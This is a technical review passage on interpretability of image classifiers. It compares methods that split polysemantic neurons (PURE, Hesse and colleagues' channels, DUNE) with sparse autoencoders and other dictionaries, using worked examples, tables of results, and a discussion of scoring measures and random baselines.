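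Dreyer and colleagues tested PURE with the same CLIP distances between image crops that they used to look for polysemantic neurons. A good split should put similar crops in the same cluster. In ResNet-101, PURE separated the crops better than clustering the layer's activations did, and almost as well as clustering the crops directly with DINOv2. DINOv2 had an advantage because it processed only the relevant crops, while PURE worked with the full images. The results were similar in ResNet-34 and ResNet-50, and with three to five clusters instead of two.

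Virtual neurons are labels for activations, not new units in the network, so PURE has to attribute each whole activation to a single feature. Suppose a dog and a maze appear together, and the lower activations are (4, 3, 1). The neuron's output is 18, and its contribution vector is (8, 9, 1). The vector's distance is 9 from the dog centre and 8 from the maze centre, so PURE attributes all 18 to the maze.

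Researchers cannot easily use feature visualization on a virtual neuron, because it has no output of its own to maximize. Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, give this as a reason to build the parts of a split neuron into the network.

### Building new channels

Hesse and colleagues first look for neurons that are relevant to at least two classes. A neuron counts as relevant to a class if it accounts for more than 3% of the layer's contribution to the class score in at least 75% of the class's training images. But a neuron that is relevant to two dog breeds may simply detect fur. So they average the neuron's contribution vectors over the images of each class, and call the neuron polysemantic if the cosine similarity between the two averages is below 0.5.

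This defines polysemanticity by what feeds the neuron rather than by how its top images look. It could misclassify a neuron like InceptionV1's dog-head detector as polysemantic, because that neuron has separate inputs for left-facing and right-facing heads. If photographs of one breed mostly showed left profiles and those of another mostly showed right profiles, the similarity between the two breeds' averages might fall below the threshold.

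Hesse and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.5 by hand, with the help of WordNet, a database that organizes words by meaning. Below 0.5, almost all the pairs of classes that shared a neuron were far apart in WordNet. This suggests that the threshold rarely selects neurons that represent a single shared concept, but not that it selects most polysemantic neurons.

Once they have found a polysemantic neuron, they add a layer with two new channels, one for each feature, and remove the connections that belong to the other feature. In the example, they remove a lower neuron's connection from the dog channel if

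ρ · (average contribution for mazes) > (average contribution for dogs)

where ρ is between 0 and 1. They choose its value automatically so that each channel responds as selectively as possible on the training images. The fur neuron contributes only to dogs and the wall neuron only to mazes. The contrast neuron contributes equally to both, so both channels keep it. Their weights are

- Dog channel: (2, 0, 1)
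- Maze channel: (0, 3, 1)

Adding these two channels would count the contrast neuron twice, so the network subtracts a third channel, the residual, which has weights of (0, 0, 1). The three channels give 9 + 1 − 1 = 9 for the dog and 1 + 10 − 1 = 10 for the maze.

### The clock and cauliflower neuron

Neuron 1660 in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 responds to digital clocks and cauliflowers. The average contribution vectors for the two classes have a cosine similarity of 0.47, just below the threshold, so their inputs overlap far more than in the dog and maze example.

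The split still worked well on validation images, which Hesse and colleagues had not used to build the channels. On images of clocks, the first new channel behaved much like the original neuron and the second was mostly inactive. On images of cauliflowers, the reverse was true. Feature visualization of the original neuron showed parts of both objects. The new channels gave cleaner pictures, although some cauliflower texture remained faintly visible in the clock channel's picture, perhaps because the two channels still share many connections.

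They also split every other neuron in the layer that met their definition. The table shows the average activation of each new channel as a percentage of the original neuron's activation:

| Images from | First channel | Second channel | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| First class | 114% | −9% | 0% |
| Second class | −21% | 125% | 0% |

Each new channel thus keeps the response to its own class and loses the response to the other. The paper's text swaps the −9% and −21%, but the table's values are more plausible. The split is exact, so each row should add up to 100%. The table's rows add up to 105% and 104%, while the text's version gives 93% and 116%. Even the table's percentages must therefore be approximate shares of the original activation.

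A channel's output can exceed 100% of the original neuron's if the split removes a connection that was lowering the activation. Suppose the dog and maze neuron also has a weight of −2 on a fourth lower neuron, whose activation is 1 for dogs and 0 for mazes. The original output for a dog is now 9 − 2 = 7. Since the fourth neuron's average contribution is lower for dogs (−2) than for mazes (0), the rule removes its connection from the dog channel and keeps it in the maze channel. For a dog, the dog channel's output is then 9, or 129% of the original, and the maze channel's is 1 − 2 = −1, or −14%.

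These results cover only images in which the original neuron contributed substantially to the class score. They show that the split separates the two features when the features are clearly present, but provide little evidence about weak activations.

### Dividing the weights

DUNE, the method of Bağcı and colleagues, needs no class labels or residual channel and can split a neuron into more than two parts:

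1. Collect a large number of the neuron's strongest activations and calculate a contribution vector for each.
2. Group the vectors with HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that looks for dense groups and decides how many there are. If it finds only one, leave the neuron unchanged.
3. Create one part for each cluster and divide every incoming weight among the parts.
4. Add up the parts to recover the original neuron.

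In step 3, DUNE checks whether a lower neuron contributes clearly more to some clusters than to all the others. If so, only the parts for those clusters share the weight. Otherwise, all the parts share it equally. In the dog and maze example, the dog part gets the full weight on the fur neuron, the maze part gets the full weight on the wall neuron, and each gets half the weight on the contrast neuron:

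- Dog part: (2, 0, 0.5)
- Maze part: (0, 3, 0.5)

The table compares these parts with the channels of Hesse and colleagues. In the last row, something else activates only the contrast neuron.

| What is present | Lower activations | Original neuron | Hesse: dog, maze, residual | DUNE: dog, maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | (4, 0, 1) | 9 | 9, 1, 1 | 8.5, 0.5 |
| Maze | (0, 3, 1) | 10 | 1, 10, 1 | 0.5, 9.5 |
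| Dog and maze | (4, 3, 1) | 18 | 9, 10, 1 | 8.5, 9.5 |
| Neither | (0, 0, 6) | 6 | 6, 6, 6 | 3, 3 |

Both methods restore the original activation in every row, and both handle a dog and a maze together, which PURE cannot. They also share a weakness, shown in the last row, where the contrast neuron activates the dog and maze parts even though neither a dog nor a maze is present. A feature that did not form its own cluster can therefore activate all the parts.

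DUNE also divides the neuron's bias among the parts, so they still add up exactly. The network has to add them before it applies the ReLU. Otherwise, the ReLU would turn a negative part into zero, and the total would be too high.

The parts can sum exactly to the original neuron without being meaningful, since splitting its weights into random groups would preserve the network's output just as well. Bağcı and colleagues tried random splits on DINOv2, and the resulting parts were no easier to interpret than the original neurons.

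### DUNE compared with sparse autoencoders

Bağcı and colleagues argue that SAEs face a trade-off between monosemanticity and faithfulness, and that DUNE avoids it. They measured faithfulness by replacing a layer's activations with each method's reconstruction and testing the network's accuracy on ImageNet. For monosemanticity, they used three measures:

- **C-Score** is based on the 100 images that activate a unit most. It measures how similar the layer's original activation vectors are at the positions where the unit responds.
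- **SIM@1** also takes weaker activations into account.
- **AI judges** compared the top nine images of two units and chose the more coherent set. Three vision-language models voted on each pair.

The only convolutional network they tested was ConvNeXtV2-Base. They split neurons in its last stage into 7.6 parts on average and compared them with four kinds of SAE that had performed well on other networks:

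| Method | Accuracy | C-Score | SIM@1 | Judges' rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 86.74% | 9.9 | 18.2 | 6 |
| DUNE | 86.74% | 32.7 | 18.5 | 4 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 86.70% | 25.7 | 29.8 | 1 |
| Matching Pursuit SAE | 86.69% | 30.4 | 33.0 | 2 |
| Matryoshka SAE | 86.67% | 23.4 | 27.5 | 3 |
| Archetypal SAE | 86.66% | 17.4 | 19.1 | 5 |

DUNE preserved the accuracy exactly, but this was only a small advantage for this network, because the SAEs lost at most 0.08 percentage points, or about 40 of the 50,000 validation images. That loss is surprisingly small given that the SAEs' reconstructions missed 15% to 26% of the variance in the activations. Much of the missing variance evidently made little difference to the classifier.

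The results on monosemanticity conflict. DUNE had the highest C-Score, but its SIM@1 was about the same as the original neurons', and the judges preferred three of the four SAEs to DUNE. One explanation is that DUNE separates the strongest activations well but not the weaker ones, where shared inputs matter more, as in the last row of the dog and maze table. This cannot fully explain the conflict, though, because the judges saw only top images.

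DUNE did much better on DINOv2, a vision transformer. The judges ranked it first, and its C-Score was 64.9, compared with 56.9 for the best SAE and 36.2 for the original neurons. DUNE also kept the original accuracy of 84.3%, while most SAEs reduced it to between 81% and 83%. One SAE lost almost no accuracy, but its C-Score was only 22.6, lower than that of the original neurons. On another vision transformer, trained with labels, the judges again ranked DUNE first, but most SAEs reduced accuracy by less than 0.2 points. The accuracy lost by using an SAE therefore depends heavily on the network.

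The comparison may also depend on the SAEs' settings, which the researchers chose to balance accurate reconstruction against sparsity rather than to make the elements as interpretable as possible. Different settings might have produced more interpretable elements.

In a further experiment on DINOv2, clustering raw activations instead of contributions raised the C-Score from DUNE's 64.9 to 80.1. But SIM@1 fell from 34.1 to 25.7, and the judges preferred DUNE. The C-Score measures similarity between the layer's own activation vectors, so it probably favours methods that group images by those vectors. This makes DUNE's narrow C-Score lead in ConvNeXtV2 less convincing, since the other two measures don't support it.

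### Can the parts control a network?

If part of a neuron represents dogs, silencing it should stop the network from recognizing dogs but not other objects. Bağcı and colleagues tested this on LLaVA-OneVision, a model that describes images, by splitting neurons in its image encoder. For each of 2,955 pairs of an image and an object in it, they silenced the units that contributed to the object and checked whether the new description still mentioned it.

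Silencing all the DUNE parts that contributed positively removed the object from 69% of the descriptions and preserved 56% of the other objects. Doing the same with the original neurons removed the object from 19% of the descriptions and preserved 78% of the other objects. The product of the two rates was 39% for DUNE and 15% for the original neurons. In further tests that selected fewer units and changed their activations by different amounts, the highest product was 32% for any SAE and 23% for the original neurons.

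This gives better evidence than top images do that the parts separate things the model uses. But DUNE's best setting also removed nearly half of the other objects, and the image encoder is not a convolutional network.

### When the layer below is also mixed

The assumption fails completely if dogs and mazes activate the same lower neurons in the same proportions. Their contribution vectors then point in the same direction, and no method that uses only the layer below can separate the two concepts.

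In a less extreme case, the lower neurons are polysemantic but still respond to different images in different patterns. Suppose a dog image produces activations of (4, 1, 1) in the lower neurons and a maze image produces (2, 3, 1). With the same weights, the contribution vectors are (8, 3, 1) and (4, 9, 1). Their cosine similarity is 0.70, so Hesse and colleagues would not count the neuron they feed as polysemantic. PURE could still separate the images, because clustering needs only a difference in the overall pattern.

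Dividing the weights works less well. If DUNE assigns the first weight to the dog part and the second to the maze part, as before, the results are:

| What is present | Original neuron | Dog part | Maze part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 12 | 8.5 | 3.5 |
| Maze | 14 | 4.5 | 9.5 |

The dog part now responds about half as strongly to a maze as to a dog. The two parts add up exactly to the original neuron, but both are still polysemantic. Splitting weights therefore requires features to arrive through mostly different neurons, while clustering only requires them to arrive in different patterns.

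The car circuit in InceptionV1 suggests that this problem occurs in real networks. The network starts to mix cars with dogs one layer before 4e:55, the cat and car neuron, so some of that neuron's inputs may already be mixed. Tracing its contributions back to the clean car detector in mixed4c could help. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that future work could cluster contributions from more than one layer.

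DUNE cannot simply divide weights across several layers, because each layer applies a ReLU before passing its activations on. Splitting the lower layer's neurons first would not help, because DUNE adds their parts together before the ReLU, so the next layer still receives only the mixed activation.

In ResNet-50, the shortcut connection can also carry a mixture past the split. Hesse and colleagues split only the last convolution, not the input that the shortcut adds to its result. If that input already responds to both clocks and cauliflowers, that part of neuron 1660's activation stays mixed.

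The four papers do not measure how often the assumption holds. On DINOv2, DUNE had a C-Score of 64.9, compared with 35.7 for random splits. This shows that contributions carry useful information about a neuron's features, but not that every feature has its own inputs.

### How the data affect the parts

The parts also depend on which images the researchers use. PURE and the method of O'Mahony and colleagues use only 100 images per neuron, so they can miss weaker responses, such as the dog-face neuron's response to flowers.

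DUNE uses far more data. For ConvNeXtV2, Bağcı and colleagues sampled two positions from each ImageNet training image and clustered the 500,000 strongest activations, about a fifth of the sample. The extra data makes weaker features more likely to form their own clusters, but it also slows the method. Splitting one layer of DINOv2 took more than a day on a single graphics processor. However, the researchers had not optimized the code, and the split only has to be done once.

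The number of parts is not a count of a neuron's features. For the same layer of DINOv2, it depended on the settings:

| Activations clustered per neuron | Minimum cluster size | Average parts per neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 1,000 | 4.0 |
| 400,000 | 1,000 | 8.0 |
| 400,000 | 750 | 11.4 |

With the first setting, DUNE split 673 of the layer's 768 neurons (88%). These neurons may not all be polysemantic, because a neuron can have several groups of inputs for a single feature. The same objection applies to PURE, which always divides a neuron into the number of clusters the researchers choose.

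Hesse and colleagues' method depends on class labels instead. It averages contributions over all images of a class, so it cannot separate two features that occur in the same class. It can also miss features that have no class of their own. For instance, a neuron that responds to clocks and human faces might be relevant only to the clock class. Hesse and colleagues expect their method to work best in late layers, where features are closer to the classes.

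PURE forms its clusters without CLIP, but CLIP is used to evaluate them. Dreyer and colleagues treat CLIP distances as a stand-in for human judgement, which they acknowledge needs testing. These distances can make one feature look like two, as they probably did with the windmills and dogs' ears of neuron 271. If the contributions for both fell into one cluster, PURE would correctly keep them together but score worse on the CLIP evaluation. DUNE's C-Score uses AI judges instead of CLIP. They could make the same mistake, although their instructions allow a common colour, texture or shape to count as a single concept.

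### Features spread over many neurons

Even splitting every neuron perfectly would not produce a list of the layer's features. In the earlier two-neuron example, the first neuron responds to dogs and cars, and the second to cats and cars. Suppose dogs, cats and cars each have their own detector in the layer below. DUNE would then split the first neuron into a dog part and a car part, and the second into a cat part and another car part. An analyst would have four parts for three features, and would have to work out that the two car parts belong together.

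A sparse autoencoder could represent cars with a single element that points towards both neurons. The method of O'Mahony and colleagues can also combine neurons. If one cluster contains only cars, its average points in the car direction, (0.707, 0.707). But finding dogs, cats and cars would require running the method on both neurons, which might find the car direction twice.

The duplication could be much worse in a real layer. With eight parts per neuron, DUNE produces about 6,100 parts for the DINOv2 layer, and a feature spread over 50 neurons could appear in 50 of them. Bağcı and colleagues acknowledge this redundancy and suggest removing parts whose activations are strongly correlated. In the example, this would leave one of the two car parts, but that part would contain only one neuron's share of the car signal, so silencing it would leave the other neuron's response to cars intact.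 To remove cars from the layer, a researcher would have to group the matching parts and silence them together.

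## Are learned features better than neurons?

In two convolutional networks, people could tell what a learned feature's top images had in common 4 to 9 percentage points more often than they could for a neuron's. This is the best direct evidence that learned features are better than neurons in image classifiers. Most recent evaluations of dictionaries use vision transformers or language models, and they show that some popular interpretability scores barely differ between trained and untrained dictionaries. A high score is also weak evidence that the network uses the feature.

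### Neurons and random directions

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues collected the images that most strongly activated single neurons and those that most strongly activated random combinations of neurons. To the eye, the images for a random combination had about as much in common as the images for a single neuron. This suggested that neurons are no different from other directions in a layer, in which case there would be little reason to study them one by one.

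*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) reached a different conclusion about the 256 neurons in conv5 of an AlexNet trained on Places. The researchers measured how well the neurons matched visual concepts that people had marked in images, then rotated the layer's activation space at random and measured again. The new axes matched fewer concepts, and larger rotations reduced the number further. Rotation loses no information, since a later layer could undo it. If interpretable directions were common, the new axes would have matched about as many concepts as the neurons did, though different ones.

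The two results are compatible because looking at top images is a more lenient test. Suppose a direction has a weight of 0.8 on a cat neuron and 0.6 on a car neuron. A cat that activates the cat neuron at 10 gives the direction a value of 8, while a car that activates the car neuron at 10 gives it a value of 6. The top images may all be cats, so the direction looks like a cat detector. A test that compares weaker activations as well with marked pixels would also include the cars, so neither "cat" nor "car" would fit the direction well.

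A random direction in conv5 combines all 256 neurons, with weights of magnitude about 0.06, roughly half of them negative. The images that activate it most are those that activate many of the positively weighted neurons at once. Similar images tend to activate the same neurons, so these top images can look coherent even if the direction represents nothing in particular.

The rotation test shows that neurons match human concepts better than random directions do. This agrees with Zhou and colleagues' finding that removing a neuron reduces accuracy on individual classes more than removing a random direction does. The test does not show that neurons are the best directions, because a method that searches for good directions may find some that match concepts better than neurons do.

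### Why a ReLU favours the neuron axes

The ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so it does not treat all directions alike. Suppose the weighted sums for two neurons are 3 and −2. The ReLU turns (3, −2) into (3, 0), which lies on the first neuron's axis. If we rotated the axes counterclockwise by 45 degrees before the ReLU and rotated them back afterwards, we would get (0.5, 0.5).

*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) uses the ReLU to explain why single neurons are often meaningful. Three neurons have eight possible combinations of positive and negative sums. The ReLU leaves all three neurons active in one combination, two in three, one in three, and none in one. When only one neuron stays active, it alone has to represent whatever the layer has detected.

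On this account, neurons that are active while the others are silent should be easier to interpret. Consistent with this, Klindt and colleagues found that a neuron was less interpretable by their measure the more closely its activity followed the average of the other neurons. This is only a correlation, and neurons that follow the average might be hard to interpret for another reason, such as responding to overall contrast.

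The ReLU also makes most random directions awkward to describe. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so a direction with many negative weights represents some features minus others, such as "fur and grass, but not wheels", and people rarely have a label for such a combination.

None of this prevents polysemantic neurons. If dogs and cars rarely appear together, the same neuron can be the only one active for a dog in one image and for a car in another.

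### Neurons as a dictionary

*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, by Fel and colleagues (2023), puts sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in the same scheme, X ≈ ZD, as k-means, PCA and NMF. Neurons fit it too if each direction in D is a single neuron:

| Method | Constraint | What a code looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Each direction is one neuron | The activations themselves, with no error |
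| K-means | Each code has a single 1 and is otherwise 0 | One cluster per activation vector |
| PCA | Directions are at right angles | Most coefficients nonzero, some negative |
| NMF | No negative entries in Z or D | Often sparse, never negative |
| SAE | An encoder computes Z, with few active elements | Sparse, with possibly more elements than neurons |

Reconstruction error cannot show whether a learned dictionary is better than neurons, because neurons always have an error of zero. The case for a dictionary has to rest on another criterion, usually how easily people can tell what its elements represent. Zhang and colleagues compared NMF, PCA and k-means on both criteria but did not include neurons.

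### An automatic comparison in an early layer

Klindt and colleagues compared neurons with directions found by all four methods and by independent component analysis, a relative of PCA. They used a ResNet-50, a convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10. They averaged each neuron's activation over the image and scored each direction by the average similarity between the five images that activate it most. They measured similarity with LPIPS, which compares two images by their activations in a separate network.

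Klindt and colleagues checked LPIPS against human answers from earlier experiments, in which people chose which of two images would activate a neuron. LPIPS matched their answers moderately well in the early layers of an ImageNet ResNet-50, with an AUROC of up to 0.71, where 0.5 is chance. The match was worse in later layers, so they limited their main comparison to an early layer with 256 neurons.

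Directions from k-means scored highest, with a mean of −0.0159, and using 128, 256 or 512 clusters made little difference. The best SAE averaged −0.0188, which was still better than the neurons. The units are arbitrary, so the scores rank the methods but don't measure how much more interpretable one is than another.

K-means may have an advantage in this test. A cluster centre is the average of similar activation vectors, so the images it selects tend to resemble each other as a whole. An element for wheels might select a bicycle, a lorry and a pram, which look different apart from their wheels. LPIPS would then give it a low score, even if it responds only to wheels.

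Klindt and colleagues also simulated the choice between two images for weaker activations. The k-means directions remained more predictable than neurons at every level of difficulty, so their advantage is not limited to the images that activate them most strongly. The advantage was largest when similarity was measured by average colour and smallest when it was measured by class label. Some of the gain may therefore come from grouping images by colour rather than by the objects or parts they show.

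They also added together the activations of every pair of neurons. Most sums were less interpretable than the better neuron of the pair, but a good fraction were more interpretable. The neurons that were already most interpretable gained the least, which suggests that combining neurons helps mainly when the individual neurons are hard to interpret.

### How well people recognize neurons and learned elements

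Klindt and colleagues took their human answers from *Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023). Participants saw nine images that activated a neuron strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images would also activate it strongly. Across a broad range of networks, neurons in larger networks were no easier to predict than neurons in smaller ones. For ResNet-50, participants chose correctly about 83% of the time.

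Guessing would give 50% accuracy. If participants either knew the answer or guessed, 83% accuracy means they knew it in about two thirds of the trials. People can therefore make considerable sense of single neurons, at least at the extremes of their activation.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, used almost the same task to compare neurons with NMF elements in two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and VGG16. They chose 80 neurons in each network, spread over many layers, and found a partner for each one:

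1. Take the 300 images that activate the neuron most.
2. Use CRAFT, the NMF method described earlier, to learn ten elements from the whole layer's activations on those images.
3. Choose the element that is most often the strongest of the ten.

They recruited 481 people online, of whom 392 passed the checks for attention and understanding. Each participant saw either only neurons or only NMF elements, in 40 trials. The table shows how often they chose the correct image, with 95% confidence intervals:

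| Experiment | Neurons | NMF elements |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, original task | 78.8 ± 1.5% | 83.5 ± 1.4% |
| ResNet-50, controlled for subject matter | 76.2 ± 1.6% | 85.1 ± 1.4% |
| VGG16, controlled for subject matter | 77.1 ± 1.6% | 81.5 ± 1.5% |

The control addresses a weakness of the original task. If all the strongly activating images show birds and all the weakly activating ones show monkeys, people can choose the image without a monkey and never notice which pattern the neuron detects. Colin and colleagues therefore matched the two groups by ImageNet label, or by a broader category when there was no exact match. They think this solved the problem only partly.

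With the control, the advantage in ResNet-50 was 8.9 points. After correction for guessing, people knew the answer in about 70% of trials with NMF elements and 52% with neurons. The elements also became easier to recognize in deeper layers of both networks, but neurons showed no reliable trend. This fits the idea that deeper layers contain clear features that single neurons do not isolate.

The comparison favoured the dictionary elements, however. For each pair, the researchers ranked only 2,900 of the 50,000 validation images, the 2,500 that activated the neuron most and the 400 that activated it least. An element that also responds to something outside this selection would still look interpretable. Choosing the most common of the ten elements also favours the neuron's dominant pattern, so the experiment does not show how interpretable the other nine are. Colin and colleagues leave dictionaries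 for whole layers to future work.

The choice of units can also change which network seems easier to interpret. With NMF elements, people did better on ResNet-50 than on VGG16 (85.1% against 81.5%), but with neurons there was no significant difference. Colin and colleagues suggest that ResNet-50 has more superposition, because its elements are spread over more neurons. They measured this with

alignment = (√p − ‖d‖₁/‖d‖₂) / (√p − 1)

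where p is the number of neurons, ‖d‖₁ is the sum of the element's weights and ‖d‖₂ is its length. The value is 1 for a single neuron and 0 for equal weights on all neurons. The averages were 0.40 for ResNet-50 and 0.45 for VGG16. In a layer of 256 neurons, an element with equal weights on 100 neurons would score 0.40, and one with equal weights on about 86 would score 0.45.

Superposition is only one reason an element might use many neurons. With ten elements for 300 images, each has to summarize a lot of what the layer detects. An element for dog heads may combine neurons for eyes, ears, snouts and fur, even if every one of those neurons is monosemantic.

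No similar human experiment has compared SAE elements with neurons in a convolutional classifier. Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026), in *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, asked people to predict where in a new image an SAE element from a vision transformer would activate. People found this consistently harder for networks trained without labels than for supervised ones. An SAE's score therefore depends on the network as well as the SAE, so results from a transformer like DINOv2 may not apply to a classifier trained on ImageNet labels.

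### Scores that disagree

Human experiments are slow and expensive, so most evaluations of SAEs use automatic scores. In the vision transformers that Chiaburu and colleagues tested, established scores did not agree with one another. They also built a score of their own, based on whether a language model can describe an element well enough to predict its activations:

1. Divide each image into a 4×4 grid and have a captioning model describe every cell.
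2. Give a language model the captions and activations for five images that activate the element strongly, and ask it for the common concept.
3. Have a language model use this concept to predict the activations in five other strong images and five random ones.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the actual activations.

One SAE reconstructed 95% of the variance in its network's activations but had an average correlation of 0.02. The highest average for any SAE was 0.43. Poor captions could account for some of the low values, since an element for a subtle texture will score low if the captions never mention the texture.

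They compared this score with the answers of 16 people on two elements, one for branches and one for water. Across 14 images, the correlation between the model's performance and people's was 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). This is encouraging, but two elements are too few to establish that the score works in general.

The encoder used to compare images can also change a score. In *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, Filus and Pokuciński (2026) examined the MonoSemanticity score, the average cosine similarity between the images that activate an element. They trained SAEs on three networks, including the convolutional ConvNeXt-Tiny from the DINOv3 family. The same SAEs scored highest with CLIP as the encoder and lowest with the ConvNeXt.

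Researchers cannot compare a score based on CLIP with one based on another encoder, because CLIP places all images fairly close together. Two arbitrary images had an average similarity of 0.52 in CLIP but only 0.07 in the ConvNeXt, so an element that responded to images at random would score about 0.52 with CLIP and 0.07 with the ConvNeXt. Researchers can still compare neurons with learned elements if they use the same encoder for both.

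Filus and Pokuciński propose counting two images as similar if they activate many of the same SAE elements. For the ConvNeXt, this agreed well with the MonoSemanticity score, with correlations above 0.75 in 16 of 18 settings. But if several elements mix cats with cars, pictures of cats and cars will share active elements, and the mixture will look coherent.

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, compared neurons and learned features directly, but only in language models. They scored fidelity, which is how well the units reconstruct the activations, and stability, which is how reliably different combinations of units can be told apart. Here stability does not mean that a second training run would find the same units. It uses a result from compressed sensing: a code with at most K active elements is unique if the largest overlap μ between two directions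 satisfies

μ < 1 / (2K − 1)

When ten elements are active, the condition allows no overlap above 0.053. A unit set's stability, scored from 0 to 1, measures how far the overlaps and the number of active elements can move from typical towards extreme values before the condition fails.

Neurons had high fidelity and low stability. Learned features from published SAEs were more stable but had lower fidelity. The low stability of neurons depends on how Hu and colleagues define overlap. In ordinary geometry, neurons are at right angles, so μ is 0 and they always pass the stability test. Hu and colleagues instead derive overlap from the layer's activations because, they argue, stretching or skewing those activations changes ordinary angles but leaves the network's output the same if the next layer undoes the change.

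This argument is weaker for a convolutional layer with a ReLU. The next layer can undo a change made after the ReLU, but a change made before the ReLU would generally alter the output, so the neuron axes are not arbitrary. The low stability that Hu and colleagues found for neurons in language models is therefore not good evidence about neurons in InceptionV1 or ResNet-50.

In Hu and colleagues' experiments, stability correlated with monosemanticity, with a rank correlation of 0.71 across 40 combinations of dataset, model and SAE. The models included two image generators but no image classifier. But the features rarely matched human concepts one to one. When Hu and colleagues compared them with an expert-made database of basic meanings, a single feature was enough for only about 1% of the meanings, and most needed more than six.

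### Can random dictionaries score as well?

A useful score should be much higher for a trained dictionary than for a random one. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on language models by fixing parts of an SAE at random values and training the rest. The table shows results for one kind of SAE on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. Probing measures how well a single element identifies a concept, such as a profession, compared with the 50% accuracy of guessing. Editing measures whether changing the elements alters one fact in the model's output and leaves others intact.

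| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 72% | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept close to random directions | 79% | 66% | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed at random directions | 57% | 69% | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random weights | 48% | 64% | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good results on the usual scores do not prove that an SAE has learned meaningful features. A large dictionary improves probing results by itself, because some of its 73,728 elements will match almost any concept by chance. In a test of how well a language model could describe the elements, an SAE with a nearly random decoder scored 0.88, while the fully trained SAE scored 0.90.

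However, two of the three baselines are only partly random. They restrict the decoder, which contains the directions, but the encoder still learns when each element should be active. The descriptions and the probing test depend on those activations, so an element can score well because its encoder has learned a real feature.

The decoder that stays close to random can also learn a good deal, even though its directions must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points. If r is a random starting direction and f is a feature at right angles to it, the direction 0.8r + 0.6f is allowed and has a similarity of 0.6 to f. The baseline that comes closest to matching the fully trained SAE can therefore learn part of each direction and all of the encoder.

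Fixing the encoder is the stricter test, because the weights that determine each element's activation are random and only the threshold is learned. About 30% of these elements still had descriptions that were right more than 70% of the time. But the fully trained SAEs were better on most measures. Across two language models, they explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better in 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

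Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, about 20 of them active at a time. When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. Three other kinds of SAE recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7% to 9%, largely the most common ones. This was a hard case because K · log(N/K), from the bound given earlier, is about 102, already more than the 100 dimensions. The results still show that a dictionary can reconstruct activations fairly well without containing the right directions.

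Their only test on images used a CLIP vision transformer. They looked at images associated with elements of trained and random SAEs and found some clearer concepts in two of the trained layers, but many ambiguous elements in the other two.

Klindt and colleagues repeated their comparison on untrained convolutional networks and found that clusters were already more interpretable than neurons. Even random filters respond similarly to images with similar colours and edges, so clustering their activations groups images that look alike. Some of the advantage of learned directions in a trained network may therefore come from the images and the architecture rather than from features acquired in training. Researchers would have to subtract the untrained gap from the trained one to find out how much. The human study of NMF elements had no untrained baseline, so the advantage of 4 to 9 points it found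 may include some of this effect.

Some interpretability scores distinguish trained SAEs from untrained ones and from random activations. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, compared all three on two vision transformers, CLIP and DINOv2. In their reported CLIP comparison, the MonoSemanticity score hardly changed between the three. Their own scores, which use human labels of photographs, were clearly lower for the untrained SAE and random activations.

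They first look for up to three elements that together are active on the images with a given label, such as "striped belly". They then use an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute, for instance the same bird with a plain and a striped belly. The elements for the added attribute should switch on, and those for the removed attribute should switch off:

score = (average change for the added attribute) − (average change for the removed attribute)

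Suppose that in 100 pairs, the elements for stripes switch on 60 times and off 5 times, an average change of 0.55, and the elements for plain bellies switch on 10 times and off 40 times, an average change of −0.30. The score is then 0.85.

The two steps can give different answers. For TopK SAEs on bird images, larger dictionaries matched the labels better, up to 2,048 elements, but the response to edited images peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. A larger dictionary is more likely to contain an element that happens to activate on striped birds, perhaps because it detects a species that usually has stripes. Editing only the stripes shows whether the element responds to the stripes themselves.

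The method Klotz and colleagues used requires only images, labels and activations, so it would work for neurons and for convolutional networks, though they tested neither. It would give a fairer comparison than top images alone, because an edited picture keeps the background and the rest of the animal the same. The test with artificial curves is similar, and because of that test, the curve elements in InceptionV1 are better supported than most SAE elements in convolutional networks.

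### Does the network use what people can recognize?

A direction can be easy to interpret and have no effect on the output. Suppose one neuron detects dogs facing left and another detects dogs facing right, and every neuron in the next layer gives the two equal weights. The difference between their activations indicates which way a dog is facing. But the next layer uses only their sum, so moving activation from one neuron to the other doesn't change the output.

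The clusters in untrained networks are an extreme example, since an untrained network does not use anything to recognize objects. The edited bird pictures do not settle the question either, because they show that the element responds to changes in the image, but not that changing the element affects the network's answer.

Colin and colleagues estimated each unit's importance by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the class score. On average, NMF elements were as important as the neurons they were paired with in ResNet-50, and slightly more important in VGG16. So people recognized the ResNet-50 elements more easily even though those elements had no more influence on the score. The estimates do establish that the directions compared with neurons were relevant to the score. But like the earlier estimates for neuron groups, they rely on gradients, so they do not show what removing an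 element would do.

Researchers could get stronger evidence by silencing an element inside the network, then silencing neurons and random directions of similar strength, and comparing the damage. They would also have to silence groups of related elements, because silencing single SAE elements changed no predictions in the aircraft classifier.

### What neurons keep

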